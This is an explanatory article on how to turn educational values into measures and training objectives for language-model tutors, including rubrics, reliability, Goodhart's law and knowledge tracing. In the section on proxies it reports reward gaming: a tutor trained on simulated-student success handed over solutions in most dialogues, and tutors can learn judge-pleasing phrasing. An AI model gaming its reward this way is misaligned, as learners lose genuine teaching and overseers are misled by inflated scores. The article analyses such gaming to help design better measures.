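# Turning Educational Values into Measurable Objectives for an AI Tutor

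## What a tutor's objective is, and why good answers are not good teaching

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches through conversation. A learner types a question or an attempt at a problem, and the program replies. Such tutors have existed for decades. Early systems such as AutoTutor worked well, but people had to write all of their subject knowledge and every feedback rule by hand, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of the field by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026). Today's tutors run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, and a developer can build a fluent tutor from a single page of instructions. Khanmigo, the tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, already reaches millions of students.

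Every AI tutor has an objective, which is the quantity its developers train, instruct or select it to increase. Often nobody has written it down. If a company chooses between two versions of its tutor by asking which one students rate more highly, student ratings are the objective, even if the company's website promises to encourage curiosity. What teachers care about can affect the tutor's behaviour only through an objective of this kind, which may leave out much of it.

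### Where the objective enters

Developers can give a language-model tutor an objective by instructing it, training it on examples or preferences, or training it to raise a score.

An instruction, or prompt, is text that the model reads before the conversation starts, such as "ask one question at a time, look for the learner's mistake, do not reveal the final answer". It changes nothing inside the model, so a teacher can rewrite it in an afternoon, but its effect can be large. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tested several models as tutors in simulated conversations based on transcripts of real tutoring. Another model scored the tutors against a rubric, a written list of criteria. With a plain prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 for rigour, roughly how hard the tutor pushes the learner to reason. When the prompt included the rubric, it scored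 0.92. Perhaps the model taught better once it had a description of good teaching, or perhaps it just produced what the scoring model rated highly. The learner was also a model, so the scores cannot show which. Prompts are also limited because nobody can spell out in advance every judgement that a tutor will have to make.

To train a tutor on examples, developers collect dialogues in which a tutor behaves well and adjust the model's internal numbers until it produces similar replies. In a variant, a person or another model marks which of two replies to the same learner is better, and training shifts the tutor towards the preferred kind. Either way, the objective is implicit in the data, and the tutor comes to resemble whatever the collectors chose. Good examples are scarce. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers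 therefore have other models write them, and that SocraticLM, a mathematics tutor, learned from 35,000 such dialogues. Dialogues with human tutors are not ideal examples either. In the transcripts that Macina and colleagues used, the human tutors gave answers or solved the problem jointly with the student in roughly 29 per cent of their moves.

Adak and colleagues conclude that training on examples teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to weigh one educational aim against another. In one comparison consistent with this, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that a small model gave away the solution in 29.3 per cent of its dialogues before training on examples and 36.0 per cent after. This kind of training can also make the model worse at solving problems itself.

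Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a number, called the reward. In the set-up of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the tutor holds eight complete conversations about the same mathematics problem with a simulated student, played by another model. The conversations differ because language models choose their words partly at random. A formula gives each finished conversation a single reward. The training program compares the eight rewards and adjusts the tutor's internal numbers so that its word choices in the higher-scoring conversations become slightly more likely and those in the lower-scoring ones slightly less likely. The tutor then moves on to another of the 10,000 training problems. It learns to hold high-scoring conversations by trial and error, without examples of good lessons. The credit for a high score is spread evenly over all of the tutor's turns in that conversation,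 including any bad ones.

That makes reinforcement learning the most direct way to pursue a value, provided someone can compute it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only problems with a single numerical answer, where a program can check success immediately, which it can't do for a history essay.

### Why a helpful model gives the answer

Language models tend to give answers by default, and Macina and colleagues offer two reasons. Much of the text that models first learn from puts the answer right after the question. Developers then train the models to be helpful, usually by rewarding single replies. This favors a full solution over a reply that holds something back or asks a question whose use becomes clear three turns later.

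How far this still holds depends on the model. Solution handover means that the tutor gives the answer, or leaves so little to do that the learner does not need to think. On 494 mathematics problems, Macina and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, handed over the solution in 98 per cent of its dialogues, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5 per cent. So the best models have largely stopped giving away answers, at least in this test, but they still help too much. With a plain prompt, four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.52 and 0.75 for avoiding excessive help, and none scored above 0.48 for rigour.

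Simply helping less would not fix this, because learners flounder without enough help. If they get too much, the tutor does the work and they learn little. In 2007 the learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma.

Suppose a learner is solving 2(x + 5) = 24. She writes 2x + 5 = 24, gets x = 9.5 and asks whether that is right. The tutor could tell her, "Not quite. The 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so you have 2x + 10 = 24, which gives x = 7." This is correct, clear and polite, and someone comparing single replies would probably give it full marks. Or the tutor could say, "Try putting 9.5 back into the original equation. What does the left side come to?" She gets 29 instead of 24, so she knows something went wrong. The tutor then asks her to write out two lots of x + 5. She sees two fives where she had counted one, corrects the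 line to 2x + 10 = 24 and reaches 7 by herself.

The second lesson is probably better for this learner. But a learner who has never met brackets has nothing to reason from, so more questions would leave her guessing. A short explanation or a worked example might serve her better. Koedinger and Aleven did not expect either the advocates of direct instruction or the advocates of discovery to turn out to be right. In a passage that the research centre LearnLab reproduces on its page *Assistance dilemma*, they argue for working out how much help, along which dimensions, suits a given goal and a given state of knowledge. A flat penalty on telling will therefore be wrong for some learners, as will a flat bonus for it. Which learners those are depends on what they already know, which no tutor can observe directly.

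### Doing well now and knowing it later

Both versions of the algebra lesson end with x = 7 on the page, so a measure based only on whether the learner got the right answer scores them the same.

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can see during practice or straight afterwards, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that let a person remember something later and use it in a new setting. They review decades of experiments in which performance and learning did not change together, including some in which the same change to practice lowered performance but improved learning.

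*The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) describes an experiment in which college students learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. One group practised all the problems about one solid before moving on to the next, and the other group practised the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but on a test a week later the mixed-order group scored about three times as high. A tutor whose objective was the share of practice problems solved would have chosen the schedule that led to lower test scores.

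Testing the learner as soon as the lesson ends does not fully solve the problem. In another experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, high-school students studied French vocabulary either for thirty minutes on one day or for ten minutes on each of three days. On a test immediately after the last session, the groups did almost equally well. Seven days later, the students who had spread out their study remembered more.

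Asking learners doesn't solve the problem either. People tend to take smooth practice as a sign that they are learning, and Soderstrom and Bjork report that this can lead them to prefer the less effective method. This counts against using student satisfaction as an objective, although it may still be worth measuring, for instance because a learner who hates the tutor will stop using it.

Harder practice is not always better. The review *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues that the benefit depends on how heavily the material already loads working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. That load grows with the complexity of the material and shrinks with expertise, so a difficulty that helps an experienced student may not help a beginner. The experiments on volumes and vocabulary also varied the schedule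 of practice but not the amount of help. They give strong grounds for distrusting practice scores, but much weaker grounds for deciding how much help a tutor should withhold. Trials of AI tutors have, however, found the same divergence between practice scores and exam scores.

### Constructs, proxies and Goodhart's law

Lasting learning and curiosity are constructs, meaning attributes that one wants to measure, as distinct from any test of them. Developers can't measure a construct directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Next week's test score and the share of practice problems solved today are both proxies for learning, but the test score is clearly the better one.

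A proxy measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, the number of questions a pupil asks in an ordinary classroom is a fair sign of curiosity. But if developers reward a tutor for that number, the tutor can easily raise it by explaining things badly, so that the pupil has to keep asking.

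Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a proxy for learning: how often the simulated student solved the problem after the dialogue, with the whole dialogue still available to it. They deliberately trained one version of the tutor on this measure alone. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over the course of a dialogue, compared with 11.3 points when the untrained model did the tutoring. The trained tutor also gave away the solution, which the student could then copy, in 89.5 per cent of its dialogues, about three times the untrained model's rate. The training had done what the formula specified, which was to raise the student's success rate. In their other versions, the researchers subtracted a penalty for bad teaching, and Macina and colleagues later changed the test so that copying no longer helps.

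The effect is easy to see in reinforcement learning because it optimises the score so aggressively, but the law applies to the other methods too. A team that rewrites its prompt thirty times and keeps the version a judge scores highest is also optimising for that score, only more slowly and by hand.

One response is to choose proxies closer to the construct, but these are harder to train on. Adak and colleagues point out that scores for each turn of a dialogue are easy for a model to learn from and easy to game. Later results are closer to real learning, but they are noisy, and it is hard to tell which of the tutor's turns produced them. So far researchers have mostly used the more immediate measures. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some form, and only 34 measured any further outcome for the learner or the task.

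### Four values and what they can refer to

Teachers want more from a tutor than correct algebra, and they often ask for four things. Mastery is knowing a skill or subject well enough to use it without help. Curiosity is the wish to find things out. Critical thinking is the ability and inclination to judge a claim by the reasons for it. Empathy is understanding what another person feels and responding with care.

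Each of the four words can describe the tutor's conduct, the learner's state at the moment or a lasting gain in the learner. This ambiguity matters for measurement because one can occur without the others. A tutor can ask intriguing questions of a learner who is bored, and a learner can be absorbed for twenty minutes and never think about the subject again. A developer who wants empathy may mean a tutor that notices frustration and answers it kindly, or learners who become better at understanding other people, and success at the first is no evidence of success at the second.

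The tutor's conduct is by far the easiest to score, because the transcript contains all of it. A lasting gain is the hardest, because someone has to test the learner weeks later without the tutor. Developers under pressure to show results will therefore tend to score conduct. That is reasonable for some purposes, since a tutor should be kind to a frustrated child whether or not kindness raises a test score.

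If a tutor's objective omits a value, training is likely to leave the tutor's behaviour on that value unchanged. Macina and colleagues used a reward that measured mathematical gains and gave the tutor no incentive to encourage the student or build rapport. Training changed much about how their largest tutor taught, but affirmations made up 1.7 per cent of its moves before training and 2.0 per cent after.

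## How to turn an educational value into a measure

A developer who wants a tutor to serve a value must first work out what would count as evidence of it. This takes six steps. This section uses persistence as the example, since many teachers would add it to the four values already named.

1. State the value in a sentence precise enough to argue with. "Pupils should be persistent" is too vague. "A pupil who gets stuck tries another approach before asking for the answer" is better, and a teacher can already object that some pupils ask for help too late.
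2. Decide whose property it is. Persistence could mean that the tutor encourages another try, that the pupil is trying hard at the moment, or that she will still do so next month without the tutor.
3. List what an observer would see if the value were present, and what they would see if it were absent. Switching to a new method after a failed attempt is evidence of persistence. Typing in one guess after another is not.
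4. Choose an instrument, such as a test, a questionnaire, a count from the tutor's logs or a rubric. For persistence as a lasting gain, it might be a set of hard problems that pupils attempt with the tutor switched off.
5. Check that the scores are reliable (they come out the same when nothing has changed) and valid (they reflect persistence and not something else).
6. Ask how the score could rise without the value rising. If the score is the number of attempts, a tutor can raise it by giving useless hints.

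The third step is harder than it looks. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes measures the company is building, including "task persistence", which is roughly how far a learner keeps working through a difficult problem. This is a reasonable start, but a long conversation about one problem could come from a determined learner or a confusing tutor, and the measure needs some way to tell them apart. In March 2026 OpenAI was still validating the measures, partly through a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

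### Working back from the claim

Evidence-centred design is a method for turning an educational value into a measure. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond set it out in *On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (2003). Test designers start with the claim they want to make about a learner, work out what behaviour would support it, and only then design tasks to bring out that behaviour.

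For persistence, the claim is that a pupil tries another approach when stuck, and the supporting behaviour is a change of method after a failure. The task therefore has to make the pupil fail at first, for example with a problem where the obvious method fails and a less obvious one succeeds. Ordinary homework would not work, because a strong pupil gets everything right first time and so gives no evidence about persistence.

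The designers also need a rule for how far each observation should shift their belief. Suppose persistent pupils change method after 70 per cent of failures and other pupils after 30 per cent, and a pupil is at first equally likely to be either kind. After one change of method, the probability that she is persistent is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70 per cent. After two, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. The second calculation assumes the two observations are independent, which they would not be if both problems used the same trick.

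Some developers already use evidence-centred design inside a tutor. Adak and colleagues cite one system that draws on it to decide how much support to give, but they warn that a good framework does not guarantee the right action on a given turn.

### Reliability

In classical test theory, every observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average over many repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores, so it runs from 0 to 1.

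The error can come from the raters, as when one teacher reads a transcript and gives the tutor 5 for encouragement while another gives it 2. It can also come from the occasion, as when a pupil perseveres on Monday and gives up on Tuesday. Averaging across raters reduces the first kind of error, and averaging across occasions reduces the second. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Three raters would raise a reliability of 0.36 to about 0.63. But if a single rater's reliability is only 0.03, three raters would reach about 0.08, and a developer would need roughly 75 to reach 0.7.

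### Construct validity

A score can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A program can count the words in a tutor's reply without error, but the count doesn't measure how well the tutor explains.

An employer can check a hiring test by comparing scores with how well people later do the job. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) deals with attributes that have no such standard to compare against. It proposes writing down what theory predicts about the attribute, then checking whether the scores fit those predictions. For example, a measure of persistence should agree at least moderately with what teachers notice in class, predict which pupils finish long projects, and hardly depend on how fast pupils type. If a prediction fails, the measure may be bad, but the theory may also be wrong or the study badly designed.

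Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), named two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as a persistence score would if it came only from algebra problems. Or it can pick up something else, for instance if pupils with weak English make fewer attempts because they can't follow the hints. Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. This matters for AI tutors because a rubric that is valid for comparing two tutors may stop being valid once someone trains either of them on it.

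### Google's rubric for tutors

Google's LearnLM project illustrates every step from principles to scores. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) describes the project's first tutor, an adapted version of Google's Gemini 1.0 model. The researchers held workshops in Britain with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mostly high-school teachers of science and mathematics. They also interviewed six teachers and academics, who advised against giving away solutions too early and recommended checking on struggling learners and treating mistakes as chances to learn.

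The team combined this advice with published research and settled on five principles. They then worked with teachers to turn each principle into behaviours that a rater could look for. They wrote separate items for people rating single replies, people rating whole conversations, and a language model that scores replies (the judge). The table gives one or two examples of each.

| Principle | Rating a single reply | Rating a whole conversation | Scoring by a model |
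|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage active learning | Keeps the student participating | Does not give away answers too quickly | Does not reveal the answer |
| Manage cognitive load | Explains concepts clearly | Breaks information into manageable chunks | Stays on topic |
| Deepen metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | Gives clear feedback identifying mistakes | Guides the student to discover their own mistakes | Identifies and addresses misconceptions |
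| Motivate and stimulate curiosity | Inspires interest or curiosity | Takes steps to stimulate interest and curiosity | Has a positive tone; responds to explicit signs of emotion |
| Adapt to goals and needs | Identifies the student's goal or prior knowledge | Explains at the student's level | Adapts to the learner's level |

Jurenka and colleagues deliberately varied the items, partly to see whether different measures of the same principle would agree. Some could hardly agree, because they reward different behavior. A tutor that points out a mistake does well on the single-reply item for metacognition, but the conversation item rewards giving students the chance to find the mistake themselves. The model-scored version of curiosity leaves out most of the construct, since a tutor can be cheerful without being interesting. Every item in the table describes the tutor's conduct, so none would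 detect whether a learner became more curious.

To rate single replies, the team recruited people with teaching expertise through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The raters first judged whether the tutor should show a behaviour at that point in the conversation, and then whether it did. Sixty-two people gave more than 66,000 ratings of the adapted tutor's replies, and a similar number of people rated Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt.

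The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Alpha was 0.36 for the adapted tutor and 0.33 for Gemini, but it varied widely between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Adapted tutor | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains concepts | 0.66 | 0.66 |
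| Promotes engagement | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Speaks encouragingly | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Inspires interest | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Identifies goal | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Monitors motivation | 0.02 | −0.04 |

People with teaching expertise therefore agreed about as much as chance would predict on whether a reply inspired interest. Jurenka and colleagues argue that there is no universal threshold for alpha and that earlier work on harmful model outputs found similar overall values. That is a fair defence of the overall figures, but a weak one for the items near zero. Alpha can also be low because almost every reply deserves the same mark, so these values don't prove that the raters judged the replies differently. But an item on which nearly all replies deserve the same mark doesn't help in choosing between tutors. In the single-reply ratings, the adapted tutor was significantly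 better on only one behaviour, promoting engagement, which was also one of the two that raters agreed about most.

### What replaced it

Google's team soon stopped trying to define good teaching for everyone and instead trained its tutor to teach as instructed. *LearnLM* (2024) describes ideal tutor behaviour as "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures, and recommends leaving the definition to the teacher or developer. Each training conversation began with instructions on how to teach, and people labelled replies by how closely they followed those instructions. A separate model learned to predict the labels, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

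The team kept the rubric to evaluate the result, but expanded it from 27 items to 29. They split items that had combined two questions, so that giving constructive feedback and acknowledging a correct answer became separate. They also made some items easier to observe. Raters had previously judged whether the tutor "breaks information down into manageable chunks", but the new wording specified bullet points and other formatting. Raters probably find that easier to agree on, but a tutor can use bullet points in a confusing explanation, so the new wording may be less valid even if it is more reliable.

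The experts' answers also depended on whether they had played the learner or read the transcript. Those who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, while those who had played the learners had no substantial preference. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) found a similar difference. In that study, 189 educators played students in blind comparisons of leading models, and 206 experts then reviewed the conversations. The role-players rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, but the reviewers preferred Gemini.

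For this comparison, the team dropped the four items on accuracy and overall quality, which left 25 under the five principles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 82.0 and 84.4 per cent on each principle. It may have been equally good at all five, or the reviewers may have formed one general impression and marked every principle to match. In the second case, the rubric would measure only that general impression. A developer could find out by checking whether conversations that score high on curiosity also score high on the other principles. Google wrote the rubric and the scenarios and built the winning model, although the raters did not know which model they were judging.

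These ratings don't show that anyone learned more. *LearnLM* states that it is unclear how well rubric results translate into learning outcomes. Google has since run a randomised trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In May and June 2025, British school students received either pre-written hints or a live tutoring session with either a human tutor or LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. Expert ratings remain useful for comparing models quickly, since a trial takes months.

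### How scores rise without the value

Schools have decades of experience with measures that became targets. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. This is Campbell's law, which is similar to Goodhart's law, and Campbell applied it to school tests.

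Researchers can check for the effect by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that carries no reward, often called an audit test. Daniel Koretz and colleagues did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991). After a large school district replaced its test, average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. When the researchers gave a sample of pupils the old test, scores on it had dropped by about half a year, which showed that pupils had become better at whichever test the district was using.

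Kentucky paid schools for rising scores on its state test. Koretz and Sheila Barron, in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), compared those scores with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils that has no consequences for individual schools. From 1992 to 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP, while eighth-grade scores rose by 0.52 and 0.13. Roughly three-quarters of the rise was inflation if NAEP captured all the real improvement, but it probably didn't, because the two tests did not cover exactly the same material and pupils may have learned some things that only the state test contained.

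Stephen Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Gains on the state's test were much larger than gains on NAEP. Texan fourth-graders improved more on NAEP mathematics than those in the rest of the country, so some of the progress was real. But the state test also suggested that the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking fast, while on NAEP the gap was large and growing slightly. An inflated measure can therefore mislead people about which pupils are benefiting, as well as how much.

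Teachers can raise test scores without cheating by moving time from untested topics to tested ones, or by drilling the form in which a question usually appears. An AI tutor in training can similarly raise its score by learning which phrases a judge counts as encouragement.

Developers can borrow the audit test. One group writes the measure used to train the tutor and choose between versions. Another group, working from the same sentence about the value, writes a second measure that is not used for either purpose. If scores rise by 0.6 SD on the first measure and 0.2 SD on the second, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the tutor fitting the first measure rather than from better tutoring.

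Google's first LearnLM project had something like this. Scores from model judges guided the team's daily work, people rated the tutor at the end of each training phase, and the two averages rose together. That doesn't settle whether model judges reproduce human ratings in general. Both measures also came from the same five principles, so comparing them could not reveal a fault in the principles. Once the later project began training on human preferences, expert opinion became a weaker check, because the tutor had been trained to produce responses favoured by people making a similar kind of judgement.

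### Who chooses the values

In the first LearnLM project, the developers chose the principles after consulting people they could easily reach. Jurenka and colleagues say that practical considerations determined who came to the workshops, and they expect views to differ across cultures. They say developers should involve learners, educators, policymakers and academic researchers. They do not list parents, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive.

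The groups want different things. Learners said in interviews that they took pride in working things out and did not want the tutor to give too much away, but the team also heard that early versions asked needless questions that slowed people down and frustrated them. The team therefore adjusted the tutor to hold back less, and its ratings for not giving away answers too quickly fell. Whether the team was right to make this change depends on whose judgement should count.

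Letting teachers choose the value, as Google later did, respects their knowledge of their pupils. In LearnLM's classroom scenarios, the tutor has to follow the teacher's or school's instructions whatever the student wants. In the scenarios for people studying alone, it has some freedom to side with the learner when the learner's wishes conflict with the instructions. This division seems sensible. But a teacher who writes "encourage critical thinking" does not control how the model interprets those words. Google's raters had already played a large part in settling that when they marked which replies followed instructions of this kind.

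OpenAI wants education systems to define success for themselves and to guide the trade-offs. Unlike a company, a government answers to voters, but its definition of success may apply in every classroom in the country, even where parents or teachers object. Someone must also decide how much weight each value should get.

A modest improvement would be to have teachers, parents and older pupils score the same few dozen transcripts before anyone finalizes the measure. If teachers agree among themselves and parents agree among themselves, but the two groups disagree, the low overall agreement reflects different views of the value rather than noise. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement without settling it.

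### Whether every aim should be measured

In *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2009), the philosopher of education Gert Biesta asks whether schools are measuring what they value or have come to value what they can measure. He distinguishes three purposes of education: giving people knowledge and skills, bringing them into a society's traditions and ways of life, and helping them become people who think and act for themselves. Tests are best at measuring the first purpose.

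Measuring the third purpose raises a more basic problem than the difficulty of writing a good test. If a school trains pupils to meet a specification of independence, the result is hardly independence, because a pupil who questions claims to earn points is doing as she is told. Pupils who know that a system is scoring their curiosity may also learn to pretend to be curious, and some parents will reasonably not want a company keeping scores of their child's character.

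The usual reply is that leaving an aim unmeasured does not protect it from a system that optimises for others. After the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 attached consequences to reading and mathematics results, the Center on Education Policy surveyed American school districts in 2007. About 62 per cent had increased elementary school time for those two subjects, and 44 per cent had cut time from other subjects or activities such as recess, though nobody had decided that science or art no longer mattered. An AI tutor has a limited number of turns with each learner, so if a digression about why a theorem is surprising is not rewarded, training will tend to remove it whenever it displaces something that is.

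The reply is strong when aims compete for the same time. When they don't, neglecting an aim may do less harm. Macina and colleagues did not reward encouragement in their experiment, and it stayed about as rare as before. The reply also doesn't show that every aim needs a score. A school can reserve some discussions for human teachers and cap the hours that pupils spend with the tutor. It can also have teachers read a sample of conversations each term, let them withdraw the tutor if they dislike what they find, and keep their verdicts out of the training data.

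## Mastery: estimating what a learner knows and choosing what comes next

Mastery is the easiest of the four values to express as a number, because a learner who has mastered a skill can show it by solving problems alone. Tutoring programs have estimated mastery from learners' answers since the early 1990s. A tutor can use the estimate to choose whether to set another problem of the same kind, move on, or go back to something easier. The estimate is less reliable when the tutor's help has affected the learner's answers.

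### Mastery learning and the choice of unit

In most classrooms, all pupils get the same time on a topic and end up knowing different amounts. In 1968 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed letting the time vary instead. In mastery learning, pupils study a small unit and then take a test. Those who fall short get more teaching and another test, and the aim is for everyone to master a unit before starting the next. Bloom drew on the psychologist John Carroll, who argued that aptitude has more to do with how long someone needs to learn something than with whether they can learn it.

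A tutor that follows this plan needs a list of units, which researchers call knowledge components. They can be as broad as "fractions" or as narrow as "find a common denominator". *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992) describes an early programming tutor that used several hundred programming rules and tracked the probability that the student had learned each one.

Units that are too coarse hide gaps. Suppose a tutor treats "adding fractions" as one unit, and a pupil correctly adds 1/5 and 2/5, then 1/7 and 3/7, then 2/9 and 5/9. The tutor records mastery, but the pupil may still think 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5. More problems of the same kind would only increase the tutor's confidence in its estimate. Adak and colleagues warn that a coarse list produces estimates that are internally consistent but educationally wrong.

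Very fine units also have drawbacks, because they take more work to write and each one gets fewer answers. A common check is to plot errors on a unit against the amount of practice. If errors fall and then jump when a new type of problem appears, the unit probably contains at least two skills.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out the classic way to estimate mastery, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats a learner as either knowing a skill or not knowing it, and keeps a running probability that she knows it. Each skill has four parameters:

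- The prior is the probability that the learner knows the skill before any practice.
- The learning rate is the probability that a learner who does not know the skill picks it up at each practice opportunity.
- The slip rate is the probability of a wrong answer from someone who knows the skill.
- The guess rate is the probability of a right answer from someone who does not.

Developers usually fit these numbers to the logs of earlier learners, for example with *pyBKT* (2021), a free software library.

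Call the current probability p, the slip rate s and the guess rate g. After a right answer, the probability that the learner knew the skill becomes

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].

After a wrong answer it becomes

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The learner may also have learned something from the attempt and the feedback. If q is the result of either formula and t is the learning rate, the new estimate is q + (1 − q)t.

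If the prior probability that a learner knows a skill is 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.69. A wrong answer instead lowers the estimate to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.15. Three right answers in a row bring the estimate to 0.98.

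Tutors commonly declare mastery when the estimated probability that a learner knows a skill reaches 0.95. If the estimates are accurate, one learner in twenty at exactly that level does not know the skill. A learner at 0.95 on each of ten independent skills has only about a 60 per cent chance of knowing them all. A higher threshold would catch more gaps but would also make more learners practise things they already know.

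The guess rate matters even more than the threshold. Suppose the tutor's hints are so generous that a learner who does not know the skill still answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The same three answers are then much weaker evidence:

| | Guess rate 0.2 | Guess rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one right answer | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| After two | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| After three | 0.98 | 0.56 |

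A tutor that kept using a guess rate of 0.2 would declare mastery when the evidence supports a probability only slightly above 0.5. With the correct guess rate, the learner would need fourteen right answers in a row to pass 0.95. Most of that rise would come from the learning step, which is based on the assumption that practice teaches. Even if the tutor ignored the answers, fourteen learning steps would raise the estimate to 0.84.

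Software can make this mistake hard to correct. *StanBKT* (2026) caps the guess and slip rates at 0.5 to prevent the fitting procedure from choosing unrealistically high values. The cap is sensible for unaided answers, but if hints have raised the true guess rate to 0.8, the model can go no higher than 0.5, and three right answers would still bring the mastery estimate to 0.81.

### What later models add

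The standard method uses the same learning, slip and guess rates for every student. It also treats skills as unrelated and mastery as permanent, as *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes. Later versions fit parameters to individual students or add a probability of forgetting.

Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four parameters with a neural network that reads the whole sequence of answers. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), it learns relations between skills automatically. For instance, it might learn that pupils who can multiply fractions usually cope with percentages. But a teacher can no longer see why an estimate changed, because the network represents the learner's knowledge as a long list of numbers with no individual meaning. The network also needs plenty of data.

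Both kinds of model require a series of answers that a program can mark right or wrong, which a conversation rarely provides. A student may reply to a question with another question, skip ahead to the final answer or ask for a different problem.

### Inferring mastery from dialogue

Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, treated each exchange in a tutoring dialogue as a small test. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label whether the student answered the tutor's question correctly and which American Common Core mathematics standards the question involved. They used these standards as the knowledge components.

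They then trained a smaller language model on the labelled dialogues. Given the conversation up to the tutor's latest question, the model estimates the probability that the student has mastered each relevant standard. It averages these probabilities to predict how likely the student is to answer correctly, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels.

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, separated the student's ability from the question's difficulty. Their model estimates both from the text and predicts success with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ability − difficulty))), where α is learned during training. When ability and difficulty are equal, the predicted chance of a right answer is one half. Separating the two matters in tutoring because a hint makes the next question easier without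 necessarily making the student more able.

The table gives each method's accuracy, then its AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Method | Khanmigo, real students | Eedi, real students | MathDial, simulated students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 51.0 / 52.5 | not tested | 60.7 / 64.2 |
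| Deep knowledge tracing | 52.6 / 53.2 | 60.2 / 54.7 | 59.9 / 63.2 |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | 58.0 / 65.8 | 64.2 / 64.9 | 68.4 / 76.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | not tested | 64.3 / 65.3 | 68.8 / 76.6 |

Language models clearly help, but the results with real students are modest. On the Khanmigo dialogues, always predicting that the student would answer correctly would have been 57.8 per cent accurate, almost the same as the best model. That dataset had only 153 dialogues, with 164 knowledge components spread over 623 labelled answers. The higher figures on MathDial come from simulated students, which are probably easier to predict.

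Modelling difficulty added very little accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran both their method and the earlier one on MathDial, theirs had an AUC 0.6 points higher. That gain is smaller than the 0.7-point difference between the two papers' scores for the earlier method. The difficulty estimates do contain some information, since a skill's estimated difficulty had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of wrong answers on it.

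The ability estimates are harder to trust. In one example dialogue from Huang and colleagues, a pupil is trying to read a bar model, which shows a quantity as a row of boxes. He gets only one of five labelled answers right, and the last two are wrong, yet his estimated ability rises from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues interpret this as gradual learning under the tutor's guidance. But the model that estimates ability may equally have learned to raise its estimate as a conversation goes on. Testing the pupil without the tutor would show which explanation is right, but the dataset includes no such test.

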